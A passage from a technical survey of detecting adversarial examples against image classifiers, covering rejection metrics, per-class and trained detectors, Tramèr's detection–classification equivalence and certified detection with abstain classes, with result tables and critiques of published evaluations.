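The guarantee holds only if A is accurate on the attacked image, and an attacker can search for images where it is inaccurate. The developer can't check A's accuracy during use, because the ideal factor depends on the correct label. Pang and colleagues compare learning A to within ξ = 0.1 to a classification task with 20 classes. They say that ensuring this accuracy for every allowed change is like training a provably robust classifier, so the theorem still leaves a hard robustness problem to solve.

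In their measurements, rectified confidence achieved about one point of the 32-point gain in accuracy possible with true confidence. They used an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and set each threshold to refuse at most 5% of the correctly classified images. Under ten steps of PGD, accuracy on accepted images was 57.2% with ordinary confidence, 58.4% with rectified confidence and 88.8% with true confidence.

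Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the check together, using five different losses, and their method still outperformed the alternatives. In another test, on CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ2 change they found that fooled both averaged 3.28, compared with 0.87 for fooling the classifier alone. But they required the attacked image to score above the median training image, a threshold that would reject roughly half of ordinary images. The change needed at a practical threshold is probably much smaller.

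### A price for refusing

Chen and colleagues object that robust accuracy with refusal rewards a system for refusing barely changed images that it could easily have classified. They propose a cost for each refusal that falls as the change grows, and call this stratified rejection. One version charges

(1 − r/ε)^t

for refusing an image that the attacker has changed by r. With a budget of 8/255 and t = 2, refusing an image changed by 2/255 costs 0.56, while refusing one changed by 6/255 costs 0.06. An accepted wrong answer costs 1. The attacker picks whichever result costs the system most, and the average over test images is the total robust loss. A simpler version charges 1 for refusals up to a chosen fraction of the budget and nothing beyond it.

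Confidence-calibrated training does very badly by this measure. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues could get every test image refused by changing it by at most 5% of the budget, which is less than half a brightness level out of 255. On digits, changes of at most 0.02 were enough for 99.3% of the images. This follows from the training objective, which already lowers the target confidence to 64% at 5% of the budget. An attacker who gains from refusals can therefore disrupt the system easily.

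Chen and colleagues' defence doesn't need joint training. It runs ten steps of PGD on each incoming image against an adversarially trained network, with a small radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels, and rejects the image if the label changes. The simpler version of the Lipschitz-margin check uses the same rule with a radius equal to the full perturbation budget, which is one reason it rejected so many clean images.

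A small radius can be enough because an attack usually has to use part of its budget to reach the decision boundary. Suppose every clean image is at least three quarters of the budget from the boundary, and the check refuses any image within a quarter of the budget from the boundary. An attacker who crosses the boundary has at most a quarter of the budget left, so the check refuses the resulting image. An attacker who uses less than half the budget can't cause a refusal, because the image stays more than a quarter of the budget from the boundary. On real data, many clean images are closer to the boundary than this, and PGD measures the distance only approximately.

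Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They set the thresholds to refuse about 5% of correctly classified clean images and designed attacks for each method. The last two columns give robust accuracy with refusal.

| System | Clean images refused | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
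| Confidence-calibrated training | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Rectified rejection | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, small-radius check | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, small-radius check | 9.6% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

Rectified rejection did no better than a plain confidence threshold, and differences of one or two points mean little with 1,000 images. The small-radius check added about nine points to adversarial training at the usual budget, even though the network wasn't trained to work with it.

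This gain depends on how well Chen and colleagues attacked their own check. The check runs PGD internally, which makes its exact gradient hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the internal attack as if it left the image unchanged. With this approximation, their best adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 57.4%, compared with 60.7% for AutoAttack, which ignores the check. A better approximation might reduce accuracy further.

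No check can improve the score if every refusal counts as a failure. Under that rule, the same system scored at most 44.4%, while the network alone scored 47.6%.

### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train one detector per class. The detector for dogs learns to accept clean images of dogs and to refuse attacked images of everything else. In symbols, the detector h_k for class k minimises

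E_other [ max_δ L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E_k [ L(h_k(x), 1) ],

where the first average runs over images of the other classes and the second over images of class k. The training is asymmetrical because the attack changes only the images that the detector should refuse. To pass a cat off as a dog, an attacker has to make the dog detector accept a cat, so those are the images it needs to resist.

The detectors can work in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The other system uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

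Individual detectors held up well in the developers' tests. The AUC of the first CIFAR-10 detector was 0.922 against 20 PGD steps and 0.920 against 500. An attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.5 to get all attacked images past the second system when its threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, compared with 1.1 for the best detector in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study. Successful attacks also tended to add visible features of the target class, as they do with other adversarially trained networks.

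On CIFAR-10, however, the method showed no clear advantage as a defence, even in these tests. The system without a separate classifier made about as many errors under attack as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The integrated system matched an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy only at thresholds where it made many more errors under attack.

The attack on the integrated system also used an inconsistent loss. After fooling the classifier, it raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, although the system uses only the detector for the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented asymmetrical adversarial training in their 2020 re-evaluation.

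### Training only the detector

Retraining the classifier usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* avoids this with RADAR, a method that leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and adversarially trains only its detector. The detector is a complete image network with two outputs, "clean" and "attacked". Its training starts with plain PGD images and continues for 20 more epochs on images from orthogonal PGD, which attacks the classifier and the detector together.

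The table shows averages over six network architectures at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. An attack succeeds if it fools both networks when the threshold is set to reject 5% of clean images.

| Dataset | Orthogonal PGD succeeds, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% |

Before retraining, the detectors separated plain PGD images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. On CIFAR-10, their average AUC against orthogonal PGD was only 0.13.

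The results after retraining are hard to believe. The best adversarially trained networks still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at half this budget, yet this classifier, which plain PGD fools at least 94% of the time, resists almost all the attacks tried once it has a detector. Nobody else appears to have attacked the system, and its developers used only orthogonal and selective PGD.

Their own tests also suggest that the attacks failed to converge. The success rate generally fell as the budget grew, and for some detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it reached 17% at smaller budgets. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as the rate at any smaller budget.

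The developers also report that, after retraining, the attack's loss stopped falling within a few steps, at values orders of magnitude higher than before. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also stall if the attack had lost its gradient. Trying more step sizes, restarting from many points or using an attack that doesn't rely on gradients would help distinguish the two explanations.

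### A second model that judges the prediction

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far also leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on detector-aware attacks. The verifier predicts a label rather than whether the input is clean or attacked.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each training image x with correct label y, an attack chooses a wrong label t and takes seven PGD steps, within a budget of 8/255, to minimise

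L(f, x + δ, t) − L(g, x + δ, y) + 0.05 · G(x + δ, t),

where f is the classifier and g the verifier. The first term moves the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second moves the verifier away from the correct one. The term G is small when the activations inside the classifier resemble those of clean images of class t.

To compute G, the researchers choose up to 256 activations per class that best distinguish clean images of that class from attacked images with the same label. They call these activations the class's signature. G measures how far the image's activations are from their usual values and whether another class's signature fits better. G resembles a range check on features, but the researchers use it only during training, to make the attacks harder to spot.

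The verifier then learns to give the correct label for both the clean and the attacked image. A distillation term keeps its predictions on clean images close to the classifier's.

When the system is in use, the suspicion score is one minus the verifier's confidence in the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" 8%, the score is 0.92. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that the system refuses about 5% of clean images.

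Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four common checks and attacked each check through its own score, using targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the bypass rate on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Check | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
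| Energy threshold | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis check, which here adds up squared z-scores, is the closest of these to a range check. On CIFAR-10, all four simple checks had an AUC of about 0.03 or less, so attacked images nearly always scored as less suspicious than clean ones.

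Two other ℓ∞ attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, had almost the same bypass rates on CIFAR-10, 57.5% and 57.1%. Both also took the verifier into account, so the result doesn't depend on one search procedure.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, the full method had a bypass rate of 53.8%. Without training on detector-aware attacks, the rate was 99.8%, no better than for the simple checks. Removing distillation hardly changed detection but lowered the verifier's clean accuracy. Removing the signatures improved detection, reducing the bypass rate in the main experiment from 57.2% to 51.1%, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

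So nearly all the benefit comes from adversarial training of the verifier. Neither using a second network nor comparing its prediction with the classifier's is enough by itself. *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* (Megyeri, 2023) reached a related conclusion about detecting images from outside the classifier's classes. Attacks on such detectors work best when they target the score the detector uses, and training should use the same score.

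The verifier is also weak against attacks under norms it was not trained on, as is usual with adversarial training. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the bypass rate was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. No training attack on a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image could exceed an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so the ℓ2 attack was larger than any of them. A full-size STL-10 image has nine times as many values, which raises that limit to 5.2, above the attack's budget. The budget was also six times the one RobustBench uses for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, so the 95.6% bypass rate is weak evidence about smaller ℓ2 attacks.

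A network that learns the correct labels of attacked images is itself an adversarially trained classifier. The verifier labels 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 87.3% of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. PGD made that network lose about 48% of its correct answers. Nearly all the attacks on the 2026 pair of networks fooled the classifier, and the pair accepted the wrong answer in about 57% of those cases. The attacks and networks differ too much for a close comparison, but the pair doesn't look more robust than a single adversarially trained network. A real attacker may succeed more often, because each attack aimed at one preset label and a real attacker could try all nine wrong ones.

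The pair's advantage is on clean images, where the unchanged classifier is right 93% of the time and the check rejects about 5.5% of images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test the check with an adversarially trained classifier. That combination would force an attacker to fool two robust networks with the same change.

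## How much can detection add to robust classification in principle?

In principle, a system that can refuse inputs can withstand changes about twice as large as one that must classify every input. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector robust at budget ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, and vice versa. Both constructions are too slow to run exactly, but the equivalence is still useful for judging claims about detection. If a detector is robust to changes of a given size, then a classifier robust to changes half as large must also exist, and researchers know much more about what classifiers can do.

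"Detector" here means the classifier and checks together. As in robust accuracy with refusal, a detector is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and never accepts a wrong label for a perturbed version within ε.

### From a detector to a classifier

The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
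3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean image x with label y, and an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to get x̂.

- If the detector accepts x̂, it returns y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the detector refuses x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
- The search may find a different accepted image, x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector is robust at ε and accepts x′, so it labels x′ as y.

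The classifier therefore returns y in every case. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy with refusal at ε.

For example, suppose a clean cat is at 0 on a line and a clean dog is at 6. The detector labels points up to 1 "cat" and points from 5 "dog", and rejects everything in between. An attacker with a budget of 4 can move the cat as far as 4 and the dog as far as 2, where the detector rejects both, so the detector is robust at 4. If the attacker moves the cat to 2, the new classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and outputs "cat".

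No classifier could be robust to changes of size 4 on this line, because a point at 3 could be either the cat or the dog moved by 3. Allowing the classifier to refuse inputs makes the task easier at a given budget. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

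If the classifier is robust at ε/2 on a clean image x, its label doesn't change within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker could find an image x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts with a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label too. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would mislabel it, which contradicts its robustness on x. The argument needs a midpoint, which exists for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms but not for every measure of distance.

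On the line, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 3 is robust at 2. If it also refuses every point within 2 of the switch, it becomes the earlier detector, which refuses everything between 1 and 5 and is robust at 4.

An adversarially trained network already contains the information needed for a good check. The developer only has to test whether the label stays the same for nearby inputs, as the small-radius check and the Lipschitz-margin detector do.

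The drawback is that the detector refuses some clean images. It accepts and correctly labels exactly those clean images on which the classifier is robust at ε/2. The best vision transformer from 2025 labels 95.76% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 74.97% under attack at 8/255. A perfect search with a radius of 8/255 would protect those 74.97% of images against changes of up to 16/255, but it would refuse about 21% of all clean images even though the network labels them correctly.

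A smaller search radius refuses fewer clean images but gives less protection. With radius r, the system withstands attacks of size ε on every image where the classifier is robust at the larger of r and ε − r. Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for two classes, and it helps explain why their small-radius check gained only about nine points. Their radius was about 1.4 brightness levels, so against attacks of size 8 the network still had to withstand changes of about 6.6. A radius of 4 would lower that requirement to 4, but an attacker could force refusals on some images with tiny changes. With the smaller radius, if an image withstands changes of 6.6, an attacker needs a change of more than about 5.2 to force a refusal.

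### How much room is there for a check?

Tramèr measured how one CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained in 2021 without external data, did at several ℓ∞ budgets. It classified 85% of images correctly at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. Combining these figures with the two theorems gives a rough estimate of what refusal could add:

| Budget | Network alone | With an ideal check |
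|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 79% | 85% |
| 8/255 | about 66% (interpolated) | 79% |
| 20/255 | below 44% | 59% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, an ideal check would therefore have added about 13 points. If a range check and a plausibility check together had raised this network's accuracy to 90%, that would have implied a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, 11 points better than this one. Better networks have higher figures in both columns, and the room for a check to help depends on how fast accuracy falls between half the budget and the full budget.

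### Testing published claims

Most detector studies don't report robust accuracy with refusal. Tramèr calculates a lower bound from the numbers they do report:

robust accuracy with refusal ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + clean error).

The bound is conservative, because one image can count towards several of these errors. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had 5% clean error on CIFAR-10, 20% false positives and at most 19% misses against adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4.0. These errors add up to at most 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. If that claim were true, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 would exist, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

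The claimed result for the same detector on handwritten digits was at least 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows four of the 14.

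| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy with refusal | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The implausible claims arose mainly because most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Others had tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. None of the developers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

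The comparison has to use current records, because classifiers improve. The Mahalanobis claim would still fail this comparison today, because it implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best network has 74.97% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector is robust. *The Odds are Odd* passed because its claim was modest, but an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to zero.

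### A combined defence put to the test

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, tested a detector called BEYOND together with adversarial training. BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of the input, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. It passes them to a second network, which has learned without labels to give similar features to an image and its altered copies. BEYOND rejects the input if too few copies get the label that the classifier gave the input, or if too few have features similar to the input's.

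The developers argue that these two plausibility checks conflict, because an attack needs a large change to get the copies mislabelled but a small one to keep their features similar. *BEYOND*, the later version of the study, reports that the system's robust accuracy against orthogonal PGD at 8/255 was 13.8% with an ordinary classifier and 94.5% with an adversarially trained one, at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives.

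The 94.5% can't be robust accuracy with refusal, which is never higher than clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks in the study label only 88.5% to 92.2% of clean images correctly. The following calculation, which is not in the study, applies Tramèr's bound:

- False positives take away 5 points.
- Successful attacks take away 5.5 points.
- Clean errors take away 7.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the network.

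This leaves 78% to 82%, so the claim implies a classifier with about 80% accuracy at 4/255. The claim passes because this is close to the 79% Tramèr measured for the 2021 network.

It might not pass if the 5.5% already includes images that the network mislabels without an attack. We would then subtract only 10.5 points, leaving 89.5%. But AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, left the combined systems with only 81.3% to 84.4%, so 89.5% is unlikely to be the true worst case. Orthogonal PGD is designed to evade detectors, so it is also suspicious that it did less damage than AutoAttack, leaving at least 83% to 87% even if we subtract all the clean errors from 94.5%. A better adaptive attack would probably lower the result.

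### What the theorem leaves open

The largest gap is in computation. The classifier built from a detector has to search a huge space of images for one that the detector accepts, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for a neural network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier matched it.

Tramèr doubts that the extra computation needed to turn a detector into a classifier explains the published claims. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but not on new ones. I find this argument fairly convincing, though not conclusive. Longer training has since raised robust accuracy by a few points, but the construction uses its extra computation when classifying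 an image rather than during training, and there is little evidence about how much that could help.

The theorem also assumes one way of measuring changes and one budget for every input. Its proof doesn't cover stickers, because the triangle inequality it relies on fails for them. If an attacker may change one small square of an image, two such changes in opposite corners produce an image that changing a single small square could not. The proof also doesn't cover a system whose budget varies from image to image, because there would be no way to tell which radius to search.

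The theorem counts any successful change within the budget, however hard it is to find, so an attacker with limited knowledge or few queries may also fail to find one that exists. A secret key, as in the Taboo Trap, or a limit on the number of attempts can make the search harder without removing the adversarial example. The theorem doesn't quantify how much such measures help.

It also does not limit what a check can gain from outside evidence such as a radar echo, because the classifier would need the same echo for a fair comparison.

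### Certified detection

Some detectors have a proof that covers every attack within a budget. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, pointed out that a method for proving a classifier's robustness can also serve as a detector. The system tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the input's label, and refuses the input if the proof fails. This catches every adversarial example within the budget, but also refuses clean images for which the proof fails.

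One digit classifier has a proven error of less than 5.8% under any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 0.1. The check would therefore refuse fewer than 5.8% of clean test digits. By Tramèr's converse, if any of the other digits were changed by up to almost 0.2, the system would either refuse the changed image or label it correctly.

A developer can also train the network to refuse. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, added an "abstain" class to the classifier, partly because refusing inputs near the decision boundary had given them a fixed trade-off between clean and adversarial errors. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, combined such a class with proofs. For an image with correct label y, the method tries to prove for every wrong class k that

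min_δ max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0,

where z_k is the score for class k, z_a is the score for abstaining, and δ runs over all changes within the budget. In words, whatever the attacker does, either the correct class or the abstain class scores at least as high as every wrong class.

Suppose one allowed change to a cat image gives scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for abstaining, and another gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5. An ordinary classifier would mislabel the second image as a dog. The network with an abstain class labels the first image correctly and abstains on the second.

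The method passes intervals through the network, much as Cheng's monitor does, to cover all changes at once. The intervals are wider than necessary, so the proof fails for some images that are safe. Training uses the same intervals, with a loss that is low if either the correct label or the abstain class has high confidence.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several abstain classes. In a toy example, clean inputs cluster around 0 and attacks around −10 and 10. One abstain class can cover only one side, and the error is about 34%. With two classes, it falls below 10%. In real networks, the extra classes tended to duplicate each other, and ten did worse than one until the researchers added a penalty for leaving a class unused.

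The table gives clean accuracy first, then the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a proof.

| Method | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, interval proofs | 49.5% / 31.6% | 31.0% / 21.9% |
| No abstain class, tighter training bounds | 46.0% / 33.1% | 33.9% / 23.2% |
| One abstain class | 44.4% / 36.4% | 33.6% / 32.1% |
| Several abstain classes | 43.3% / 38.6% | 33.8% / 35.4% |
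| Several abstain classes, tighter proofs | 43.3% / 42.5% | 33.8% / 37.2% |

The abstain classes help most at the larger budget. However, in the last two rows at 16/255, more images are proven safe than are labelled correctly when clean. This can happen only because the proof also counts an image as safe if the network refuses its clean version. In the last row, at least 3.4% of test images are proven safe even though the network refuses their clean versions. The number of clean refusals may be much higher, because the published clean error combines refusals with wrong labels.

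Robust accuracy with refusal doesn't count those images, so at 16/255 it can't exceed 33.8% for the networks with several abstain classes. The same problem affects a comparison by Tramèr, who found that certified detectors closely match certified classifiers at half the budget. The detector with one abstain class has proofs for about 37% of images at 8/255, and the best certified classifier has proofs for 39% at 4/255. The match may overstate the detector's robustness, since some of its proofs could be for clean images it refuses.

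The 42.5% figure at 8/255 means that at most 57.5% of images can be attacked successfully, but Baharlouei and colleagues report a PGD success rate of 60.3% for a network with almost the same clean error. The two tests may have used different networks or counted clean refusals differently.

Training for these guarantees lowers accuracy far more than ordinary adversarial training does. At 8/255, these networks label fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The experiments with several abstain classes cover only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, because training with proofs still takes a lot of compute on larger datasets.
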